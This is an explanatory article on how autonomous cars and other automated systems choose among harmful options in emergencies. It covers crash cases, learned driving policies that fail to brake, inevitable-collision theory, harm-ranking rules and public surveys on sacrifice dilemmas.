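# How autonomous systems choose among harmful options in emergencies

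## What it means for a machine to choose among harmful options

Driverless cars, automated aircraft and power grid controllers sometimes face a no-safe-option situation, in which every action still open to them does some harm. The machine always acts, because carrying on unchanged is one of those actions. For decades engineers wrote the rules for these situations by hand. Much of the decision now comes from a learned policy, a rule that maps what a system senses to what it does. Its parameters are set by training on data or simulated experience. It is an open question whether a learned policy chooses reliably when only harmful actions remain. Answering it starts with examining what the machine computes in the second or so before impact.

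On the morning of 23 January 2026, for example, one of Waymo's driverless Jaguars was passing a queue of five stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives its speed as 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran across the road between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Jaguar braked but hit her near its front right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braking cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact.

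### The decision pipeline

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides a self-driving car's work into five steps: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. For sensing, cameras record colour and texture, lidar builds a three-dimensional map from reflected laser light, and radar measures the range and speed of objects. Perception turns these readings into a list of objects with their positions and velocities. In Santa Monica, that list included a small pedestrian at the edge of a stopped SUV. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, including whether the child might keep running, stop or turn back.

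Planning generates manoeuvres for the car and scores them against those possible futures. A planner on that street might compare braking in a straight line, braking while steering towards the kerb (the direction the child is running) and braking while steering into the stopped queue. Control converts the best-scoring manoeuvre into brake pressure and steering angle, and then the cycle starts again with fresh sensor data. Every step takes time, and at 17 mph a car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so it travels three quarters of a metre during a delay of a tenth of a second. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said "Milliseconds really matter" in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, using the similar example of an object appearing from behind a parked car.

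A ranking of harms would be part of the scoring step. The University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash* describes a planner with an explicit ranking. Once it judges that a collision is inevitable, it compares all the available manoeuvres. It first tries to avoid pedestrians, then weighs relative speed, angle of impact, vehicle type and differences in mass. A formula of this kind, which scores how bad each outcome is, is called a harm function. The Waterloo engineers wrote theirs by hand and did not address whether a car should favour its own occupants. On the street in Santa Monica, a pedestrian-first rule would prefer scraping along the stopped queue to hitting the child, if the steering could take effect in time and nobody else was stepping out of those cars. The planner would have to predict both conditions, and errors in those predictions could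 lead it to choose the more harmful manoeuvre.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular design, separate components carry out the steps and pass their results through fixed interfaces. Engineers can replace one component without rebuilding the rest, and after a crash they can trace the fault to a particular step. But the interfaces lose information. Kapse notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a label but drops the surrounding scene, which the planner could have used, and that an error in an early step spreads to all later ones.

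An end-to-end design trains one network from sensor input to driving output. When the output is wrong, the training procedure traces the error back through the entire network and adjusts it. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a small 1989 neural network that turned camera and laser images into steering commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, treat 2024 as the commercial turning point. That year, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network from the cameras to the controls.

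The contrast between modular and end-to-end systems is less sharp than the labels suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and notes that such systems keep plenty of internal structure. Waymo's deployed system is both modular and trained end to end. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. A third learned component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo (2026) still described the same fast-and-slow arrangement in August. Waymo's description does not specify how much of the validation layer is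 learned.

A planner that lists and scores its options leaves a record that investigators can inspect afterwards to see what it considered and why it chose one of them. A network that outputs a single trajectory may leave no such record. Any preference it has between hitting a car and hitting a wall is spread through its parameters, and investigators can find it only by changing the scene and watching how the output changes.

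### How a learned policy gets its behaviour

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving by reducing the difference between the policy's actions and the driver's. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, and strengthens the behavior that earns more reward. The reward is a number that designers assign to outcomes, such as points for progress and a penalty for a collision. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the common approach as imitation learning first, so that the policy handles ordinary driving competently, and then reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases. Imitation alone is weak on those cases because the recordings contain few of them and human reactions in unusual situations are inconsistent.

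Reward design matters more in an emergency than on an ordinary trip. If every collision carries the same penalty, hitting someone at 6 mph is penalized as much as hitting them at 17 mph, so training on that reward does not favor braking once contact is certain. For the car to learn to reduce harm, the reward has to account for the severity of the crash.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the policy stumbling on good behaviour at least occasionally. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested this on ReCogDrive, a research driving model. They rendered pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera images, on the path the car had gone on to drive, and had the model propose 32 trajectories for each of 300 such scenes. In only 26.3% of the scenes did the proposals differ enough in reward to teach the model anything, and in only 1.3% would training have reinforced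 a safe trajectory. The later stages of the model's original training had made matters slightly worse. With a stationary car two seconds ahead and the test vehicle moving below 20 km/h, the sight of the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by 10.39 percentage points after the first training stage, by 4.88 after imitation learning and by 3.29 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8. (The first two stages also differ in the part of the network that outputs the trajectory, so the training data may not explain the whole of that drop.)

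A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Emergencies are prone to it because competent drivers mostly avoid them, which leaves few examples for training or testing. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran NVIDIA's research model Alpamayo 1.5 on 273 moments from real driving logs with a stationary object ahead, most of them cars parked at the kerb. The model's plans ran into the object in 2.5% of samples, compared with 58.1% in simulated scenes with an obstacle standing in the lane. Testing on the logs alone would have missed the problem.

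Designers also define an automated system's operational design domain in advance. This is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale set by the standards body SAE International. The NTSB explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving within restricted areas or conditions and, if something fails, brings itself to a safe stop, called the minimal risk condition. Distribution shift can still occur inside the domain. In Santa Monica the road was dry and the morning clear, but a child ran out between stopped cars, the sort of event that ordinary driving data seldom contains.

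### Three cases behind the same crash

A car that hits something may have had no safe option. It may have had one and failed to find it. Or it may have driven on as usual because its software didn't identify the situation as an emergency. The damage can look the same in all three cases, and published discussions often fail to distinguish them.

Whether a safe option exists depends on physics. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If a stationary obstacle is *t* seconds ahead at the current speed, the distance available is *vt*, so braking is enough only when *v*/(2*a*) is less than *t*. With hard braking on a dry road, about 8 m/s², and half a second of warning, the limit is 8 metres a second, or 29 km/h. With a full second, it doubles to 58 km/h. These limits assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, and steering may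 avoid a crash when braking cannot. A moving machine is in an inevitable collision state when every possible manoeuvre would end in a crash.

Researchers can apply such a test to many crashes at once. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) generates collisions in the driving simulator CARLA. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment sampled shortly before impact, the car had either five metres of free space to the side or enough room ahead to brake to a stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 metres to spare. By that rule, 39.8% of collisions were avoidable with CARLA's built-in traffic controller driving and 84.1% with a learned controller. The rule is generous, because free space to the side helps only if the car has time to reach it. Still, by this measure, the car had a safe option in most of the learned controller's crashes.

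The best evidence of a missed safe option comes from Cercola and colleagues. In a simulator built from real recordings, they put a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and let the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 replan repeatedly as it approached. Gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² at the relevant moments would have stopped the car, but front collisions rose from about one in four runs without the added vehicle to about four in five with it. In a second test, they stopped a vehicle that was already in the recording. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent contact, the car slowed but still hit the vehicle 13 times.

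The researchers located the fault with two further checks. A simple classifier reading the network's internal visual data could tell scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one almost perfectly, so the information was present. They also added a term to the trajectory generator that penalised plans close to the obstacle. When they gave it the obstacle's exact position and left the trained parameters alone, contacts in those 24 scenes fell to zero, so the network could produce the stop. The fault was that its planned speed followed the car's own recent speed far more than anything in the camera images.

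Alpamayo 1.5 also writes out its reasoning before it plans, and Theodoridis and colleagues used that text to examine the same gap. For most inserted pedestrians, the text changed to an instruction to slow or stop and mentioned the person, but the trajectory seldom slowed enough. In the model's best condition, a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of its plans were still unsafe. These tests scored a single four-second plan, so they would miss a correction in the next planning cycle. The closed-loop runs by Cercola and colleagues suggest that such corrections often do not happen. Both papers concern research models, not the software in commercial robotaxis.

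The results with inserted cars were different, and closer to an unrecognised emergency. Alpamayo 1.5 described the stationary car as stationary in only a third of cases, and its usual instruction was to keep a distance, which suits a moving vehicle. The boundary between recognised and unrecognised emergencies is not perfectly clear, because information about a hazard can be present in a network's internal data without appearing in its written reasoning, and can appear in the reasoning without changing the action. An emergency may also involve no obstacle. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle where the lanes are clear. A system that checks only for free space would detect no reason to turn round.

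These cases need different remedies. When no safe option exists, the best a system can do is use a harm function to pick the least harmful manoeuvre. When the system misses a safe option, it needs better training or a component that overrides unsafe actions. The ReCogDrive result is encouraging because a short extra round of training on edited scenes raised the benefit of seeing the obstacle from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while barely worsening ordinary driving. When the system doesn't recognise an emergency, a harm function that waits for an emergency signal never runs, so the system needs better detection and a backup plan.

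Which case a crash belongs to also depends on the moment from which it is analysed. In Santa Monica, by Waymo's account, the system recognised the child at once and braked hard. There may have been no way to avoid touching her from that moment, but there was a few seconds earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with equal braking, a car approaching at about 16 mph would have stopped in the distance this car took to slow from 17 to 6 mph (the square root of 17² − 6² is 15.9). This calculation uses rounded figures and is not a reconstruction of the crash, but it shows how small a difference in speed separated the two outcomes. A 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, addresses this earlier moment in its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opens an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school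 at drop-off time. Waymo's estimate that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph does not answer that question, because it takes the approach as given.

### Aircraft, power grids and the kinds of evidence

The same distinctions apply to aircraft. If a light aircraft's only engine stops, it can glide a limited distance. If no runway is within that distance, the pilot or autopilot must choose among fields, roads and water, each with its own risk to the people on board and on the ground. If the aircraft landed in a field because the planner failed to find a runway within reach, the runway was a missed safe option. If the engine lost power gradually and nothing detected the loss until the runway was out of range, the emergency went unrecognised. Unlike a car, an aircraft cannot stop and wait as its default response.

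On a power grid, supply must match demand from second to second. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and if it drops too far, other generators disconnect to avoid damage and the failure spreads. Automatic relays therefore cut off some customers so that the rest keep their supply, a measure called load shedding. Engineers plan this harm in advance, including who will bear it. Load shedding is a choice among harmful options only if reserve plants and batteries could not have covered the gap in time.

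Each kind of evidence about such choices answers a different question. Theory can establish when no safe option exists and how to rank the others consistently. Surveys show which harms people would accept, and law determines which rankings a designer may use, but neither shows whether a machine can carry them out. Simulation can repeat one emergency thousands of times and compare training methods, provided the simulator is accurate. Track tests check whether a learned manoeuvre still works with real tyres and delays, but only in a few staged layouts. Proofs cover every state, but only within their assumptions. Tests of runtime monitors and fallbacks measure how often a system detects that it is in unfamiliar conditions and what happens next. Accident investigations reconstruct what deployed systems did, one case at a time. Crash statistics measure harm over millions of miles but seldom reveal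 what options the car had.

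## Theory: when no safe option exists and how the remaining options can be ranked

A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away will hit it, whatever its driver or software does next. LaValle's 2006 textbook on motion planning uses this case to introduce the set of all inevitable collision states, in the section *The region of inevitable collision*. Most real cases are harder to recognise, because they depend on everything the vehicle could still do and on where the objects around it are going. Fraichard and Asama defined such states generally in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), and later work on robot safety builds on their definition.

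### Inevitable collision states

The state *s* of a car is its position, heading, speed and steering angle. A plan ũ sets out all its steering and braking from now on, and Ũ is the set of every plan the car could physically carry out. At time *t*, a car following plan ũ covers a patch of ground A(ũ(*t*)), and object number *i* covers a patch Bᵢ(*t*). In the notation of Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, *s* is an inevitable collision state if and only if

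∀ũ ∈ Ũ, ∃*t*, ∃*i* : A(ũ(*t*)) ∩ Bᵢ(*t*) ≠ ∅

This means that every plan eventually brings the car into contact with some object. If even one plan avoids contact forever, the state is not in the set. The object can differ between plans. Suppose the car can only stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian, or steer left and hit an oncoming van. The car could avoid either object if it were the only one there, but with both present a collision is inevitable. Software that checked the objects one at a time would not detect this.

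The region of inevitable collision grows with speed. LaValle shows that it covers only the obstacle itself when the vehicle is at rest, and that it extends outwards with the square of the speed because stopping distance increases at the same rate.

For example, a pedestrian might appear 10 metres ahead of a car whose brakes respond after 0.3 seconds and then slow it at 7 m/s². At speed *v*, the car needs 0.3*v* + *v*²/(2 × 7) metres to stop. Pek and Althoff's *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* uses this stopping distance as the safe distance when the obstacle ahead is stationary.

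| Approach speed | Distance covered before the brakes act | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | stops short |
| 35 km/h | 2.9 m | 9.7 m | stops short |
| 40 km/h | 3.3 m | 12.2 m | 20 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 17.9 m | 38 km/h |

The limit is just under 36 km/h. A car going about 4 km/h faster hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

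Steering does not help much at 50 km/h. Once the 0.3 seconds have passed, the car reaches the pedestrian in another 0.42 seconds. Even if the tyres used all their grip for steering, at the same 7 m/s², the car would move sideways by only ½ × 7 × 0.42², or about 0.6 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide would still hit someone standing in the middle of its path. Pek and Althoff note that the last possible evasive manoeuvre combines braking with steering, but with these numbers the combination gains only a centimetre or two. Whether there is a dilemma therefore depends on the approach speed. At 30 km/h the car stops in time, but at 50 km/h it is in an inevitable collision state unless the pedestrian moves.

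Software cannot check infinitely many plans, so it checks a sample. Althoff and colleagues note that this makes the answer conservative. If one sampled plan avoids a collision, the state is certainly not an inevitable collision state, but if all of them fail, a safe plan may still exist outside the sample. This caution is useful in ordinary driving because it keeps the car further from danger than necessary. It becomes a problem when the same check decides whether to start ranking harms, because the software may then choose whom to harm while a safe manoeuvre is available.

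*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated car that chooses among 15 combinations of acceleration and steering rate. The car looks about two seconds ahead and treats the situation as a dilemma when every combination causes an accident. In one run, it swerved to avoid a pedestrian, got into a critical situation with an oncoming vehicle and hit a wall. The short horizon had caused the crash, because the car found a clear path when the researchers let it plan one step further ahead. However, the extra step raised the computing time from 60 seconds to 802, which is too slow for use on the road.

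### Passive motion safety

The definition also assumes that the planner knows where every object will be at every future moment, which it never does for people. Fraichard, in the research magazine *ERCIM News*, describes two ways to model this uncertainty. A conservative model assigns to each object every position it could reach, while a probabilistic model gives each position a likelihood. Only conservative models allow proofs of safety, but they soon leave the planner no free space. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) considers an object whose top speed is known but whose future motion is not. The area where it might be is a disc that grows at that top speed until it covers the whole map. No plan can avoid the disc forever, so every state becomes an inevitable collision state and the concept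 stops being useful.

Their response is a weaker guarantee called passive motion safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. Fraichard sums this up as "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". A state is passively safe if at least one braking plan keeps the robot clear of everything until it has stopped. If every braking plan hits something while the robot is still moving, the robot is in a braking inevitable collision state. The planner now has to look ahead only for the longest stopping time, during which the discs stay small enough to leave some free ground.

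Bouraine and colleagues built passive safety into a navigation program, PassAvoid. At each time step, the program tries a set of steering and acceleration commands and keeps those that lead, without contact, to another state from which the robot can stop in time. The commands it tries always include the next piece of a braking plan it has already checked, so at least one passes. A robot at rest is passively safe by definition, so a robot that starts at rest remains passively safe at every step. The program also treats every point on the edge of the robot's view as a possible moving object, to account for people hidden behind obstacles. The researchers ran it only in simulation.

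The guarantee covers only the robot's own motion. A stopped robot counts as safe even while something is running into it, so a car that stops in front of a lorry on a motorway complies. If every moving object followed the same rule, no collision could happen, because at least one party to any collision is moving, but children running across a road do not follow it.

Guaranteeing that a vehicle will be at rest before any collision also requires very low speeds. Someone who runs at 3 m/s from behind a parked car, one metre from a vehicle's path, reaches that path in a third of a second. A vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s² with no delay can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 8 km/h or less. Cars routinely pass parked cars faster than that, which creates a risk that the strict version of the theory rules out. Bouraine and colleagues mention circling as a plane's equivalent of braking,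 but an aircraft without engine power can circle only until it runs out of height.

### Reachability and the safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, maps all the dangerous states at once instead of checking them one at a time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the method as a game between two players. One player controls the vehicle and tries to keep it out of a failure set, such as all states in which two aircraft are less than five miles apart. The other controls everything uncertain, such as wind or the second aircraft, and tries to push the vehicle into that set. This second player may react instantly to the vehicle's controls. Real wind doesn't, but the assumption ensures that the analysis covers the gust that would be worst for whatever the pilot chose.

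The backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which the opponent can force the vehicle into the failure set at some moment within a time limit *T*, however well the vehicle responds. A backward reachable *set* includes only states that lead to failure exactly at *T*, which makes it less useful for safety. The states outside the tube form the safe set, from which at least one manoeuvre keeps the vehicle out of danger over that period. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines the tube without an opponent. With no time limit, this version contains the states from which every control eventually leads to failure, the same form as Fraichard and Asama's definition.

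Engineers find the tube by computing a value function *V*. Let ℓ(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the failure set, counted as negative inside the set. *V* is the smallest value ℓ takes during the remaining time if both players play as well as they can. The tube consists of the states where *V* is zero or less. In the braking example, *V* can be calculated by hand. If nothing disturbs the car, *V* is the distance to the pedestrian minus the stopping distance, which is +2.5 metres at 30 km/h and −7.9 metres at 50 km/h.

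In general *V* has to satisfy a differential equation,

min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *u* of min over *w* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), ℓ(*x*) − *V* } = 0

where *u* is the vehicle's control, *w* is the disturbance and *f* gives the rate at which the state changes. At the end of the period *V* equals ℓ. At any earlier time at least one of the two terms is zero. If ℓ(*x*) − *V* is zero, the vehicle is as close to failure now as it is going to get. Otherwise the closest approach is still to come, and *V* stays constant along the path that best play produces. The solution also supplies the best control in each state, which is the *u* in the equation. A safety filter, a component that corrects a policy's actions before they take the system out of the safe set, can use the same function.

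The equation becomes impractical to solve as the number of variables grows. The classical method divides the state space into a grid and computes *V* at every point. With 100 points per variable, a car described by its position, heading, speed and steering angle needs 100⁵, or 10 billion, points. Adding a pedestrian with two position and two velocity variables raises this to 100⁹, or a billion billion, and each further pedestrian multiplies it by 100 million. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five variables. It also presents an exact method that avoids this limit, but only for systems that split into parts with independent dynamics.

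Neural networks can approximate *V* without a grid. The program DeepReach trains a network so that its output satisfies the equation at sampled states. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, explain that the result is very sensitive to which states are sampled. They sample along the trajectories that the current network predicts under best play, rather than evenly. An approximate *V* can put a state on the wrong side of the boundary, and the dangerous mistake is calling a doomed state safe. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a correction based on sampled scenarios, but it restores safety only with some probability. That may be good enough for most driving, but it is less reassuring for emergencies, which could easily be among the few states that the guarantee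 leaves out. Researchers have nevertheless driven a real car with a learned safe set.

Pek and Althoff compute a part of the safe set that is certainly safe, instead of trying to find the whole set. They start from a car standing still behind a stopped obstacle, which is safe, and work backwards to states from which the car can reach that position without a collision. Their program checks whether the car has enough distance to brake or change lanes, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of other road users. The proof depends on assumptions taken from traffic law, such as that nobody drives backwards in a lane, and it does not cover a driver who cuts in illegally.

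A partial safe set leaves a region where the planner cannot determine whether a safe manoeuvre exists. Sampling leaves the same uncertainty, and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most approximations of inevitable collision states are either too conservative or give no proper guarantee. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) avoids sampling by using reachable sets, but its algorithm is for static surroundings. On a busy street, a planner will often have to choose a manoeuvre without establishing whether a safe one exists.

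### Ranking the remaining options by expected harm

When no plan is provably safe, the planner needs probabilities. Althoff and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a number, the chance of a collision under the best plan available:

PCS(*s*) = 1 − max over ũ of P(no collision when following ũ)

An inevitable collision state is the special case where the probability of collision equals 1. One way to keep the calculation manageable is to count only the riskiest object in each time step. This gives a lower bound on the danger, so it can rank two plans in the wrong order. Suppose one plan passes a single person with a 0.18 chance of contact and another passes two people with a 0.15 chance each. The shortcut selects the plan with two people, but if the two risks are independent, that plan's true chance of hitting someone is 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28.

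Expected harm also takes severity into account. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds up the results. For person *k* and action *a* it is

H*ₖ*(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × severity of that outcome for *k*

De Moura and colleagues measure severity as the change in a person's velocity in the crash, multiplied by a factor for physical vulnerability. In most cases, their car achieves the steering setting it selects with probability 0.8 and ends up at each of the two neighbouring settings with probability 0.1. The expected harm of an action therefore includes the harm from these neighbouring outcomes.

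This gives one number per person, and the planner still has to combine them. Suppose a car must pass two cyclists. Passing on the left gives the nearer cyclist a 0.30 risk of serious injury and the other none. Passing between them gives each a risk of 0.18. A planner that minimises total harm goes left, because the risks add up to 0.30 rather than 0.36. A planner that protects the worst-off person goes between them, because the highest individual risk is 0.18 rather than 0.30. Better sensors would not settle which rule to use, since both rules use the same risks.

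A designer can choose a rule between minimising total harm and protecting the worst-off by raising each person's risk to a power *p* before adding the risks up. When *p* = 1, the sum is total harm, and as *p* grows, the rule approaches protection of the worst-off. For the two cyclists, the choice switches when *p* reaches about 1.36 (where 0.30*ᵖ* = 2 × 0.18*ᵖ*). Two manufacturers who both say they minimise harm, with some extra concern for those at greatest risk, could therefore build cars that make opposite choices in this case.

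De Moura and colleagues compared three rules in a simulated dilemma with two pedestrians crossing, a vehicle coming the other way and barriers along the pavement. The car hit a pedestrian under all three, at 3.1 m/s under the total-harm rule, 4 m/s under the worst-off rule and 4.5 m/s under an egalitarian rule that gives extra weight to unequal harm. Under the egalitarian rule, the car could have held its speed and steered hard, which would have given the two pedestrians expected harms of 4.69 and 0. It accelerated instead, which gave them 4.91 and 4.60 and also raised the harm to the people in both vehicles. The rule favoured this action because it spread the harm more evenly, even though it left everyone worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it makes the rule a poor way to reduce harm, whatever the public would prefer in surveys about victims.

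The other two results are harder to interpret. The researchers say the car was in the same state each time, yet the total harm listed for the same action (slowing slightly while steering hard) is 10.6 under the worst-off rule and 5.0 under the total-harm rule. This is probably because the planner counts later crashes when it estimates the harm of earlier actions, and the two rules would choose differently later on. With the figures listed for the total-harm rule, both rules would have picked the same action. The set-up was also narrow. The listed actions changed the car's speed by at most 1 m/s², a seventh of the braking in the pedestrian example, and the vulnerability factor was 1 for everyone, which treats pedestrians as no more fragile than people inside cars.

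### Strict priority among rules

When a planner adds up harms, enough of a minor harm can outweigh a serious one. A rulebook prevents this by listing rules in order of priority, each with a function that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. The list might begin with not hitting people, then not hitting vehicles, then staying in lane, then riding comfortably. Minimum-violation planning looks for the trajectory that breaks the top rule least, and uses each lower rule only to choose among trajectories that tie on every rule above it. If braking in lane would hit a pedestrian and crossing a solid line would hit nobody, the car crosses the line, however badly that breaks the lane-keeping rule. The University of Waterloo's planner, which tries to avoid pedestrians before considering other factors, works partly this way.

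Large weights can only approximate a priority order. De Moura and colleagues made the penalty for coming too close to other road users about ten times that for breaking traffic rules, so that the car would not trade one for the other. With a ratio of ten, a long enough series of traffic offences could still outweigh a collision, which a true priority order would rule out.

Strict priority lets a tiny difference on a higher rule outweigh a large difference on a lower one. If one manoeuvre has a 0.010 chance of injuring a pedestrian and another has a 0.009 chance but is certain to cause a violent crash between vehicles, strict priority for pedestrian safety selects the crash. Treating small differences as ties can prevent this, but it can also leave no best option. Suppose that differences below 0.005 count as ties and that three manoeuvres carry pedestrian risks of 0.010, 0.006 and 0.002,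 with the riskier ones doing better on the next rule. The 0.010 manoeuvre then beats the 0.006 one, and the 0.006 one beats the 0.002 one, but the 0.002 one beats the 0.010 one because their difference is too large to count as a tie. Sorting risks into fixed bands avoids this circular ranking, but a tiny difference across the edge of a band can still determine the choice.

A priority order also doesn't settle the case of the two cyclists, because the rule that protects people covers both. The designer still has to decide whether that rule should minimize total harm or the harm to the worst-off person, or else add a higher rule, such as a ban on moving risk onto someone who was not in danger.

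### When the probabilities are wrong

All these rules take the probabilities as given. A policy's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the cases where it assigns something a 5% chance, that thing is true 5% of the time. Poor calibration can reverse a choice even when the harm function is perfect.

Suppose a car's camera detects a shape in the road that may be a person or an empty bag, and the car is too close to stop. If the shape is a person, braking will cause serious injury with probability 0.5. If it is a bag, braking does no harm. Swerving into a barrier avoids the shape but is certain to cause some harm, which the designers count as 0.04 of a serious injury. If *q* is the probability that the shape is a person, braking has an expected harm of 0.5*q*. The two options have equal expected harm at *q* = 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, so the car should brake if *q* is below 8% and swerve if it is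 above.

A policy that reports a probability of 5% calculates an expected harm of 0.025 for braking, so it brakes. If the true probability is 15%, the expected harm of braking is 0.075, nearly twice that of swerving. Over a thousand such encounters, braking would cause an expected 75 serious injuries, while swerving would cause harm equivalent to 40. An error changes the choice only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. A policy that reported 15% when the truth was 40% would make a larger error but still choose correctly. The threshold also depends on the severity estimate. If braking injured a person with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5, the threshold would move to 16%, and braking would be correct even at a true probability of 15%.

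Good calibration on average does not prevent this. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the policy estimates a 5% chance that a shape is a person. The true rate is 3.9% in the 900 cases that occur in ordinary conditions and 15% in the 100 that occur at dusk near a school. About 50 of the shapes turn out to be people, so the policy looks well calibrated, yet it makes the wrong choice in all 100 cases at dusk. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately for the kinds of situation in which the choice is close, but few emergencies have been recorded to check against.

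### The objection to minimising cost

Even with perfect probabilities, the option with the lowest score may be one that nobody should choose. Suppose two people have run into the road. Staying in lane gives each of them a 0.3 risk of death, while mounting the pavement gives a bystander a 0.5 risk. The total-harm rule sends the car onto the pavement because 0.5 expected deaths is fewer than 0.6. A harm function that allows for vulnerability can also direct a car towards a motorcyclist with a helmet and away from one without, which penalises the rider who took care. De Moura and colleagues write that some actions may be morally unjustifiable even if they minimise harm, and that future versions of their method need rules as well as quantities.

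*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) warns that minimising cost can favour doing nothing, because a car that never moves incurs no cost. It also warns that the balance between safety and travel time is subjective, so a car may optimise a badly designed cost function perfectly and still behave unacceptably.

One reply is to forbid certain acts outright and minimise harm among the remaining options. This handles the pavement case and can be written into a rulebook. But the system still needs a way to choose when every option is forbidden, and an absolute ban starts to look wrong if the people in the road are a school class rather than two people. Another reply is to add a penalty for objectionable acts, such as bringing a bystander into danger. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, but enough harm from the alternatives will always outweigh it, and somebody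 has to justify its size.

Kraus and colleagues propose borrowing the standard from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If B is less than P × L, the harm was reasonably foreseeable and whoever skipped the precaution may be liable. The car's action would be compared with what a reasonable automated vehicle would have done, which human experts would define for each scenario. In their example, a child follows a ball into a quiet residential street. Slowing and stopping would have raised the car's costs from 9,000 to 37,000, a burden of 28,000. The expected loss is 0.60 × 1,869,000 for a death, plus 0.25 × 162,000 for a serious injury, plus 0.15 × 7,100 for no accident, or about 1,163,000. The burden is smaller than the expected loss, so the car should have stopped. On a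 busy highway, an abrupt stop would get the car hit from behind, which raises the burden to 1,878,000. That exceeds the expected loss of about 868,000, so the car would be excused for not stopping.

This gives designers a standard from outside the company that built the car, an advantage over a private cost function. But the test is still a form of cost minimisation, because it compares expected costs and puts a price on a child's life. It will not persuade anyone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever the expected costs. It also needs good probabilities as much as the other methods do. The highway verdict depends on the assumption that the driver behind fails to stop, and if that were unlikely enough to cut the burden by a little over half, the result would go against the car.

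## Surveys, preference training and law: which harm people would accept

Every rule for ranking harms includes choices that measurement cannot settle, such as whether a passenger counts for as much as a pedestrian. Designers can look to public opinion or the law for guidance, but the two sometimes conflict, most clearly over age. A policy that learns from people's judgements could therefore learn to choose in ways that a legislature has banned.

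### Approving of a sacrifice and buying the car

Much of the debate goes back to six online surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. They recruited a total of 1,928 US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that must either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% judged the sacrifice more moral. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved until it reached the level found in the first survey.

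People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of one. In the third survey, people imagined a family member in the car with them. On average, they still rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if that killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they would buy themselves.

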